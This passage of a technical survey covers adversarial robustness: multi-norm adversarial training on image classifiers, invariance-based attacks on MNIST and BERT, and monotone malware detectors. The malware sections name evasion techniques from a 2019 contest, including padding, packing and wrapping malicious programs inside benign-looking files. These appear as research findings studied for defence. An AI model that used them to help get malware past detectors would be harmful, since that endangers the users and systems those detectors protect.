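| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

These accuracies are for networks trained with the max strategy. Mixing in rotations lowered accuracy severely, while mixing L∞ with L1 lowered it by only about three points. A linear classifier helps explain the difference. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, so the effects of two additive changes also sum. If a full L∞ attack lowers the correct class's score by 6 and a full L1 attack lowers it by 4, half of each lowers it by 5, which is less than L∞ alone. Neural networks are often close to linear for small changes around an image. This argument doesn't apply to rotations, because they move pixels instead of adding to them.

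Even for L∞ and L1, mixing the two can give an attacker more power if the classifier is not nearly linear. Tramèr and Boneh proved this with their toy task, using slightly different budgets. With 400 weak features of mean 0.1, let the L∞ budget be 0.15 and the L1 budget 3. A non-linear classifier that limits the influence of the strong feature can reach at least 65% accuracy against an attacker who must choose one norm. An attacker who may mix them can use two-thirds of the L∞ budget to reduce the mean of every weak feature to zero and one-third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. The input then contains no information about its class, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

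A defender could also train against mixtures of changes, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of basic changes. Later researchers mostly focused on the three norms and on improving joint training.

### One attack that searches all the norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that the max strategy uses poor attacks. It runs a complete L∞ attack, a complete L2 attack and a complete L1 attack, and compares them only at the end. Each search ignores what the others have found. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines them in one search:

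1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Work out the best next step under each norm. The L∞ step changes every pixel value by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes a few values a lot.
3. Move each of the three resulting images back inside its own budget.
4. Keep the one with the highest loss and start again from there.

The search can switch norms at any step, which lets it reach altered images that no single-norm search would find. But the image it returns always fits one of the three budgets, so MSD doesn't train the network on mixtures.

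On MNIST, the MSD network had a union accuracy of 58.4% and an accuracy of 98.3% on unaltered images. Maini and colleagues' own versions of max and avg had union accuracies of 42.1% and 34.9%. Maini and colleagues used more attacks than Tramèr and Boneh and restarted each from several random points. The fairest comparison of the two methods uses the older, weaker tests, on which the same MSD network scored 65.2%, against the 52.4% that Tramèr and Boneh had reported for max. This result also shows that the shortfall in 2019 was not a limit set by the data, since a better search on the same network design closed about two-thirds of the gap to 71.8%.

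MSD was also easier to tune. Maini and colleagues trained many MNIST networks with different settings. Only 10% of the max networks exceeded 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD networks exceeded 50%. To get reasonable results from max and avg, they had to manually alter the L1 attack used in training. They linked the failures to threshold filters, which they could reduce in MSD networks by adjusting the step sizes.

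They then trained CIFAR-10 networks against all three norms, with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The L∞ and L1 budgets are larger than Tramèr and Boneh's, so the scores are lower. MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for avg, 34.9% for max and 15.6% for a network trained against L∞ alone. On MNIST, max had scored higher than avg. MSD's accuracy on unaltered images was 81.1%, slightly below the L∞-trained network's 83.3% and avg's 84.6%.

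MSD's advantage nearly disappeared with a larger network and Tramèr and Boneh's smaller CIFAR-10 budgets, where it reached 63.2% against their 61.1%. The ideal of 66.2% left little room for improvement, and the two scores come from separate groups' experiments, so the difference is weak evidence that MSD is better in that setting.

### Cheaper training for several norms

Adversarial training is slow even for one norm, and running three full attacks on each image nearly triples the computation. To reduce it, Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, started from a network already robust in one norm and trained it for only a few more passes through the data. They also dropped the L2 attack, because robustness to L∞ and L1 changes should already provide most of the L2 robustness they wanted.

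Their reasoning for dropping it is geometric. Consider CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon_\infty = 8/255$ and an L1 budget of $\varepsilon_1 = 12$. Some changes with an L2 size of only about 0.22 fall outside both budgets, so robustness to the L∞ and L1 sets alone doesn't guarantee robustness at the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But a linear classifier that withstands both sets also withstands every mixture of them, for the same reason that mixing L∞ and L1 attacks gains nothing against it. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the set of all mixtures has radius

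$$\varepsilon_2 = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - a + a^2}},$$

where $a$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. Here $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty = 382.5$ and $a = 0.5$, which gives about 0.61. That is more than the 0.5 required. The proof covers only linear classifiers, and Croce and Hein conjecture that it holds approximately for neural networks.

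Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), alternates between L∞ and L1 attacks and adjusts how often it uses each. To compare it with earlier methods, they took one L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and gave it three more passes through the training data with each method. The comparison includes stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which picks one of the three norms at random for each batch of images.

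| Extra training | Unaltered images | L∞ (8/255) | L1 (12) | Union accuracy | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| avg | 84.2% | 43.3% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| max | 82.2% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

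All five methods raised union accuracy by more than 30 points and ended within two points of each other. E-AT's L2 score was 68.1%, as good as those of the methods that trained on L2 attacks. Their training times differed much more. MSD took about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, because it calculates the loss for three candidate steps (though it uses only one gradient), and the max and avg strategies took about three times as long. E-AT's three passes took roughly eight minutes in total, not counting the training of the original network.

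MSD clearly outperformed max in Maini and colleagues' experiments, but its advantage here was only 0.4 points, less than the variation between repeated runs of max. A robust starting point may make the choice of training attack less important. Adding the new norms lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on unaltered images and by three to five points against L∞ attacks. The original L∞ training had already caused most of the usual drop in accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, from around 95% to around 84%.

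Croce and Hein raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 to over 51% with a much larger network. They needed only one pass through ImageNet, a far bigger collection of photographs, to produce what they describe as the first ImageNet model robust to several norms.

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, concentrated on the L∞ robustness that this extra training destroys. They found that even a single pass of L1 training on an L∞-trained network removed a large part of it. Their method attacks each image once in L∞ and once in L1. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the L∞ attack, it adds a penalty when the predictions for the two altered versions differ. The total loss is

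$$L = L_{\text{max}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{max}}$ is the loss on the worse of the two altered images, $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another), and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty pushes the prediction under L1 attack towards the correct prediction the network already makes under L∞ attack. On the training images, after one pass, RAMP kept 14 percentage points more union accuracy than E-AT.

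For networks trained from scratch, Jiang and Singh also wanted to limit the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. They noticed that a network given 50 passes of ordinary training before adversarial training ended up more accurate both with and without an attack. RAMP therefore runs ordinary and adversarial training side by side, compares how each would change the weights in every layer, and adds the useful part of the ordinary update to the adversarial one.

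A medium-sized network trained this way reached 44.6% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and 81.2% accuracy on unaltered images. When used to further train networks that were already robust, RAMP reached up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. The 53.3% figure is only about two points above what Croce and Hein reported three years earlier. RAMP also needs two attacks per image where E-AT needs one, so it loses some of E-AT's time savings.

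### The budget as an assumption

All of these methods fix the size of each budget in advance, so a defender who covers every norm may still choose the wrong sizes. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* measured how much accuracy this loses within a single norm. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ PGD attacks, with budgets in brightness steps out of 255. The last row is the paper's own model, a threat conditional network (TCN).

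| Training budget | No attack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| TCN, told the budget | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

A defender who prepares for a budget of 8 loses 11 points of accuracy when nobody attacks, while one who prepares for a budget of 1 loses more than half of the attainable accuracy at 8. Defenses fail more gradually when the budget changes than when the norm does. Underestimating the attacker is the worse error because it can leave almost no protection, whereas overestimating him moderately reduces accuracy on easy inputs.

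TCN is a single network that takes the attack budget as an additional input. During training, it meets attacks of different sizes and receives the size each time. A small add-on turns the budget $\varepsilon$ into a scale $\Gamma(\varepsilon)$ and a shift $B(\varepsilon)$ for every channel of the network's internal features $h$, which become

$$h' = (1 + \Gamma(\varepsilon))\,h + B(\varepsilon).$$

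The learned scale is smaller at larger budgets, so the network damps its features more for stronger attacks. The add-on increases parameters by 4.6% and computation per image by about 0.1%, which takes far fewer resources than keeping five separate networks.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* claims that TCN matches or surpasses the best specialist at every budget under all the attacks tested, but its own AutoAttack results contradict this. At a budget of 8, TCN scored 25.3% and the specialist 31.3%. With a larger network, the scores were 24.5% and 37.5%. TCN's accuracy fell by about 20 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD, while the specialist's fell by 12, so the PGD results probably overstate TCN's benefit. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger TCN scored 21.8% even under PGD, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

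TCN also needs the attacker's budget as an input, and an attacker has no reason to reveal it. A defender can set the input permanently to 8, but accuracy on unaltered images then falls from 93.9% to 87.4%, which is still better than the specialist's 84.1%. If the defender instead sets it to 0 for the best accuracy on unaltered images, a PGD attack with a budget of 8 reduces accuracy to 11.7%. The paper leaves estimating an unknown budget to future work.

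## Classifiers that ignore changes they should notice

All the defences so far reward a model for keeping its answer when an attacker alters the input. In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) describe this stability as the common understanding of robustness. But stability is desirable only while the true answer stays the same. An attacker can also change what an image shows without changing the model's answer, for example by editing an approved picture into a forbidden one that an image filter still passes.

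Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both attacks. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ the label people would give, and suppose they agree on the original image $x$. The attacker produces an altered image $x^*$ within the budget $\varepsilon$. The two kinds of adversarial example are then

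$$\text{sensitivity-based:}\;\; f(x^*) \neq f(x),\;\; \mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x),$$
$$\text{invariance-based:}\;\; f(x^*) = f(x),\;\; \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x).$$

A change that the classifier wrongly ignores counts only if people still see a real class in the altered image, so smearing a digit into a blot doesn't qualify. When an attack instead changes the classifier's output, researchers usually assume the true label is unchanged because the alteration is small.

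### A 3 that becomes an 8

A handwritten 3 becomes an 8 if someone closes the two gaps on its left side. If the gaps cover 20 black pixels, an attacker limited to changing 20 pixels can turn them all white. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can only raise them to 0.3, but can also dim the original strokes from 1 to 0.7, which makes the new strokes stand out more. With a budget of 0.4, the new strokes reach 0.4 and the original ones fall to 0.6, so the image looks much more like an 8 in uneven ink.

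At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the threshold filters that protect Mądry and colleagues' network from faint noise also erase the new strokes, leaving a slightly dim 3.

The conflict doesn't depend on this particular network. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that alters the true class of $x$. If the defender's budget is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that gives one answer throughout the ball of that radius around $x$ must be wrong about some image inside it, and a certificate for the ball proves that the model makes this mistake. If the budget is smaller, the conflict disappears, but the model may still fail on larger changes that people consider harmless.

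A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A defender with such a distance could label every new image correctly by keeping one example of each class and finding the nearest. Conversely, a defender with a perfect classifier could get an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between images of the same class and 1 otherwise. This definition is demanding because it requires a picture of a cat to be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of a dog. A defender who only wants a small ball around each image that contains no other class needs less, so the proof doesn't rule out useful approximations.

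### From unlimited changes to small ones

The idea began with networks that had no adversarial defence. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that they could run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ignores the rest. They combined one image's scores with another's unused numbers and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as a standard one, and a gradient-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary network.

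Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training loss, which a network can minimise by finding enough evidence to predict the label, without using all of it. To test this, they added a pixel to each MNIST training digit, with its position indicating the class, and left it out at test time. Their network then misclassified 57% of the digits. A new loss, which penalised class information in the outputs not used for classification, cut the error to 35%.

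These attacks had no size limit, which makes the definition too broad. An attacker could replace an 8 with any unaltered digit that the model already mistakes for an 8. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) therefore turned to small changes, and argued that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make this weakness worse. An extreme case is a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is useless even though no attack can change its answer. A more realistic case is rounding every pixel to black or white, which Schott and colleagues had found surprisingly effective against L∞ attacks. Rounding can make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4, so that no classifier can tell them apart.

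### Asking people what the digits are

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on 100 random MNIST test images. For each, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits and looked for the closest match to the test image. For the L0 attack, which limits the number of altered pixels, they grouped the pixels that differed most into clusters, copied different combinations of clusters into the original, and used a generative model to pick the most convincing result. Successful images differed from the originals by a median of 25 pixels. For the L∞ attack, they moved every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 towards its value in the matching image. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor.

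Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful on an image if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The L0 attack succeeded on 55% of images. The automatic L∞ attack succeeded on 21% at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while hand-made changes succeeded on 26% and 88% at the same budgets.

These results undermine the usual robustness score, which counts every change of answer as an error. A classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong on each image that someone could turn into another digit. Going by the hand-made images, it could score at most about 74% at a budget of 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. Mądry and colleagues' network scores about 90% at 0.3. The 74% is rough because it comes from only 50 images, but it suggests that part of the network's score comes from ignoring changes that people notice.

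The next table compares each model's usual score ("robust") with how often it agrees with people ("agrees") on the automatically altered images whose label had changed. The usual L0 score covers changes to up to 25 pixels.

| Model | L∞ 0.3: robust | agrees | L∞ 0.4: robust | agrees | L0: robust | agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% | 0% | 80% |
| L∞-trained (0.3) | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% | 0% | 56% |
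| L2-trained | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% | 40% | 27% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% | 63% | 47% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every test, and the two models with the best L∞ scores at 0.3 never agreed with them. Greater robustness didn't always mean less agreement, since Binary ABS resisted L0 attacks best but agreed with people more often than the L2-trained network. The agreement figures at 0.3 come from only about 21 images, and the undefended network had a different architecture from the others.

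In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues removed the difference in architecture by training the same network at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Its agreement with people fell as the budget rose, and even budgets below 0.1 made agreement worse than with no defence. The network trained at 0.2 scored only 6% against ordinary attacks at 0.3, and it was also worse than the undefended network at recognising digits that the researchers had altered by 0.3 or more.

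They also tested a certified model whose designers had proved an accuracy of at least 87% for all L∞ changes up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, agreement fell to 12%. People had changed their label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so the model seems to have missed nearly every change that led people to choose a new label. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people now labelled differently.

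### Why ordinary tests miss it, and whether photographs are affected

An overly robust model can still do well on normal test images. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so the dataset contains few of the in-between drawings that would expose the problem. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which one feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, defines the class. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, usually matches the class in the cleaned-up data but not outside it. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on this data and withstands any L∞ change up to 0.99. But changing the first feature by just over 0.5 reverses the true class without changing the classifier's answer. The number of bright pixels in an image may work like the second feature, because in MNIST it predicts the digit 8 fairly well and withstands L∞ changes of 0.4.

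The evidence for photographs is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with the bird replaced by a pineapple and one with barely visible noise of equal L2 size. A model that ignores all changes of that size must give the pineapple image the same label as the original. They concede that nobody could yet train models robust enough to show this effect on such images.

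On CIFAR-10, whether a change alters what a person sees depends on the perturbation budget. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) consider L∞ changes of 8/255, the usual budget, imperceptible. They find that changes of 32/255 often alter what a person sees, and that changes of 16/255 are a mixture of the two kinds. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) give a counterexample at the usual budget, a bird that becomes a deer within 8/255.

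Synthetic data avoids the need for human judges. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) tested node classifiers on artificial graphs, using a reference classifier to determine when a change to the graph altered a node's true class. At common perturbation budgets, every model kept its original prediction for many nodes whose true class had changed.

A recent finding seems to favour robust models. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) altered images as much as possible while preserving a network's internal response. The changes that L∞-trained networks ignored were, on average, more interpretable than those an ordinary network ignored. This doesn't contradict the MNIST results, which concern a network's final answers under small changes. Tramèr and colleagues already knew of a similar result for internal features and treated it as a separate question.

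### Choosing the budget more carefully

The simplest response is to use a smaller budget, which removes the logical contradiction for any image with no other class nearby. The MNIST experiments suggest that the weakness remains, since networks trained at small budgets also became less responsive to larger, meaningful changes. A smaller budget also gives up protection against larger harmless changes.

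Addepalli and colleagues found that raising the perturbation limit in ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 improved accuracy under a 16/255 attack from 15.8% to 26.7%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the loss to contradictory training examples, such as a frog that the attack has made look partly like a deer but that is still labelled "frog". Their method treats such images separately and lets the model's prediction shift partway towards the new class. Because asking people about every image would cost too much, the method uses the model's own prediction instead of human judgements. This could go wrong in the cases that matter, where the model's prediction doesn't reflect the change.

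Balaji and colleagues give each training image its own budget, which shrinks by a small step if an attack fools the model and grows if the attack fails. On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's accuracy on unaltered images from 83.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under attack at 8/255 fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose about 12 points on unaltered images but fell 13 under attacks of 16/255.

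Balaji and colleagues report that images with small budgets often looked ambiguous to them too. But the method doesn't check whether the true class has changed. If a model ignores the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8, the attack counts as a failure and the budget grows, which makes the problem worse. The robustness gains from adaptive budgets may also be fragile. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), a related method called MMA did no better than standard adversarial training against strong attacks such as AutoAttack.

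### Training on both kinds of example

A defender can also train the model on examples that have been meaningfully changed and relabeled. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this on MNIST, using Mądry and colleagues' architecture, in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They generated 500 altered digits with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm, had ten people label them, and tested the networks on digits altered by hand.

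| Training | Unaltered images | Sensitivity-based (L∞ 0.3) | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| L∞ attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| L∞ attacks, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both together recovered more than half of the lost agreement with people, but lowered ordinary robustness by ten points. The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues used the algorithm's target labels instead, an ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

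Changes that alter meaning are easier to produce automatically in text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model fickle if its answer changes when a synonym replaces a word, and obstinate if its answer stays the same when an antonym reverses the meaning. One of their models judged two questions about the difference between analogue and digital systems to be duplicates, and became more confident after "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of them.

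Their method, balanced adversarial training (BAT), compares the model's internal representation of a sentence $x$ with those of a synonym version $x_f$ and an antonym version $x_o$. With $d$ for the distance between representations and $m$ for a chosen margin, the better of its two variants adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$\max\left(0,\; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\right).$$

The penalty pulls the synonym version towards the original and pushes the antonym version away. The table gives the success rates of attacks on the language model BERT, so lower is better. The two tasks are judging whether one sentence follows from another and spotting duplicate questions. A2T is a form of ordinary adversarial training, and SAFER is a certified method that trains on random synonym swaps.

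| Training | Inference: synonyms | Inference: antonyms | Duplicates: synonyms | Duplicates: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| BAT | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made the model much less fickle and somewhat more obstinate, as expected from the MNIST results. A2T didn't make BERT more obstinate on either task, so the trade-off depends on the training method. BAT improved on ordinary training in all four columns without reducing accuracy on unaltered text, but it was much less resistant to synonyms than SAFER. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they improved the trade-off but didn't remove it.

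Some of the antonym attacks counted as successful may not have exposed errors, because reversing one word doesn't always change the right answer. BAT also trained on the same kind of antonym swap that the test used, so its scores are weak evidence of how it handles other ways of reversing a sentence, such as adding "not". When Chen and colleagues tried adding "not" on models trained with SAFER, they found a trade-off on duplicate questions but no significant one on inference.

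## Malware detectors that assume attackers only add content

A malware author has less freedom than someone altering a photograph, because the altered file must still run and do its damage. Changing a byte at random will probably break the program, and deleting the code that steals passwords defeats its purpose. Adding harmless content is much easier. The program can run without using the added content, but a detector that weighs suspicious features against reassuring ones may treat it as evidence that the file is harmless.

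*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces evasion by adding content to Lowd and Meek, who showed more than twenty years ago that spammers could get past filters by adding words common in legitimate email. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which nine of ten papers on evading detectors of malicious PDFs assumed an attacker who only adds content. This assumption also appeals to defenders because it lets them build a detector with a guarantee that holds however much the attacker adds.

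### Scores that additions cannot lower

Suppose a detector records which features a file has, and write $x \le x'$ if file $x'$ has every feature of file $x$. A detector with malice score $f$ is monotone if

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

An attacker who can only add features can then never lower the score.

For example, suppose an ordinary detector and a non-negative detector both flag any program that scores 4 or more. Both add 3 points if a program records keystrokes and 2 if it contacts an unknown server. The ordinary detector has learned that harmless programs often contact a popular file-sharing service, so it subtracts 4 points for that. The non-negative detector cannot subtract points, so it gives this feature a weight of 0.

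| Malicious program | Ordinary detector | Non-negative detector |
|---|---|---|
| Records keystrokes, contacts the unknown server | 5 | 5 |
| Also contacts the file-sharing service | 1 | 5 |
| Contacts the file-sharing service instead of the server | −1 | 3 |

The addition gets the program past the ordinary detector but not the non-negative one. The replacement gets it past both, because it removes a feature that had raised the score.

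The same example shows why monotone detectors are less accurate. A legitimate remote-support tool might have all three features. The ordinary detector gives it 1 point and passes it, while the non-negative detector gives it 5, the same as the malware. Raising the threshold to 6 would let both the tool and the malware through.

In a neural network, non-negative weights in every layer have the same effect, provided the activation function never decreases as its input increases. Constraining only the last layer isn't enough. Herzog and colleagues did this in an Android malware detector and could still evade it every time, because additions lowered the values that reached the last layer.

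### The price in missed malware

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) chose features according to whether an attacker could easily add or remove them. An attacker can easily make a program import an extra library, but removing one that it uses means rewriting code. The reverse is true of digital signatures, since anyone can strip one from a file but few malware authors can get one from a trusted company. Incer and colleagues therefore used the absence of a trusted signature as a feature, because an attacker can easily add it but rarely remove it. They discarded features that attackers could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

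Incer and colleagues used data on 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014 by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. At each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of the malware on average and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless files. The monotone detector caught 61.9% and wrongly flagged 1.0%. They call the 13-point difference in detection the cost of security, although some of it may come from the discarded features rather than monotonicity.

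Flagging a file if either detector flagged it recovered most of the loss. One such pair caught 73% of the malware with about 1% false positives. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and attackers could not hide those files by adding content. They could still hide the 17% that only the other detector caught.

Fleshman and colleagues applied non-negative weights to MalConv, a neural network, and to a simpler model that looks for short byte sequences. Both detectors read a file's raw bytes. They were trained on 2 million files and tested on 80,000. The assumed attacker knew everything about the model and could append any amount of unused content. In the table, precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the model flags.

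| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Evaded by added content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 91.3% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 91.1% | 91.5% | 88.5% | 0% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from missed malware, not false alarms. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because antivirus companies already prefer missing some malware to blocking their customers' programs. The loss of accuracy was larger for spam filters. On one collection of emails, adding seven words got every message past an ordinary filter. Non-negative weights stopped the attack but reduced accuracy on normal email from 96.5% to 82.6%.

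In theory, nothing should have evaded the non-negative MalConv. The 0.6% that did got through because the network fills short files up to a fixed length with a padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Adding content to a file replaced some of the padding in the network's input, which lowered the score, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

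### The 2019 evasion competition

Fleshman and colleagues excluded packing, a common technique that compresses or encrypts a program's contents until it runs. The following year, contestants in a public competition could use packing against the group's model. The security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, organised the contest with the antivirus tester MRG Effitas and the malware-analysis company VMRay.

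Elastic's announcement, *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, describes a contest to evade three models: MalConv, non-negative MalConv and EMBER LightGBM, a decision-tree model that uses features such as a file's headers and imported libraries. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and the models' code and parameters. They scored a point for each model that a modified program evaded, up to 150 points, and each program had to behave as before when the organisers ran it.

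MRG Effitas, the organiser, reports in *Machine learning evasion contest* that about 70 people registered and 11 evaded at least one model. The winner, William Fleshman, shares his name with the first author of the paper on non-negative networks. He reached 150 points on 28 August, and another contestant did the same a few hours later. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) report in *Shallow Security* that they evaded all three models with all 50 programs. An employee of the antivirus company ESET had a provisional score of 133, according to the company's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world*.

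Contestants padded files, packed them, or did both. Ceschin and colleagues hid each malicious program inside a new, ordinary-looking file and added content from harmless software. The program still worked as before, but a detector that reads a file without running it could no longer detect the features that had given the program away. Non-negative weights don't help against this, because the score falls when suspicious features disappear.

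Ceschin and colleagues also found that padding alone, with at least 10,000 pieces of text from harmless files, hid many of the programs from all three models. Non-negative MalConv should have resisted this, and the padding flaw is one possible reason it didn't. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites three other studies in which appended content evaded the model.

The competition is poor evidence about commercial products. Elastic warned that none of the models was fit for real use, partly because the organisers had set the thresholds low enough to catch all 50 original programs. Ceschin and colleagues ran the models on the 448 programs in a clean copy of Windows. Non-negative MalConv flagged 88% of them as malware, MalConv 71% and LightGBM none. Contestants therefore had to make malware look less suspicious than most of these Windows programs to evade non-negative MalConv, and at least two did so for every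 file.

CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports that the organisers added a track for defenders in 2020. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the winning system, which combined several kinds of model with a defence that tracks earlier submissions.

### Changing features and changing programs

A detector's guarantee concerns its list of features, but an attacker edits a program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these the feature space and the problem space. Let $\varphi$ be the procedure that turns a program $z$ into features $x$. In the feature space, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the detector err on $x + \delta$. In the problem space, he needs a real edit $T$, and the result is

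$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

The extra term $\eta$ stands for side effects. To add one harmless function, for example, an attacker may also have to add the code that supplies its inputs and the libraries it needs, and the features of these additions may raise or lower the score. This difficulty hardly arises with images, because an attacker can set each pixel separately.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that a problem-space attack must specify:

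- the edits available to the attacker
- the behaviour that the program must keep
- how plausible the result must look to a person inspecting it
- which automatic clean-up steps, such as the removal of unused code, the edits must survive.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that a problem-space attack, which edits the program itself, requires a successful feature-space attack, which alters only the features extracted from it. A successful feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can make every permitted feature change by editing the program. Otherwise, the altered features may correspond to no working program, so tests that only alter feature lists can overstate the danger.

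To test whether real programs could evade a detector, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically transplanted working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Using a collection of 170,000 apps, they evaded DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. Producing each app took a few minutes on average. They only added code, so even an attacker who can only add content was a realistic threat to detectors without monotone protection.

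A one-way assumption can fail even when the attacker only adds to the file. If a feature measures the proportion of suspicious bytes in a file, adding harmless bytes lowers it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that common features such as histograms have this problem. The robustness guarantee therefore requires both a monotone classifier and features that the attacker's edits can only raise. The paper also proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one with suitably processed features. The choice of features therefore matters as much as the classifier, and the paper proposes learning the two together.

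### A cheaper monotone detector

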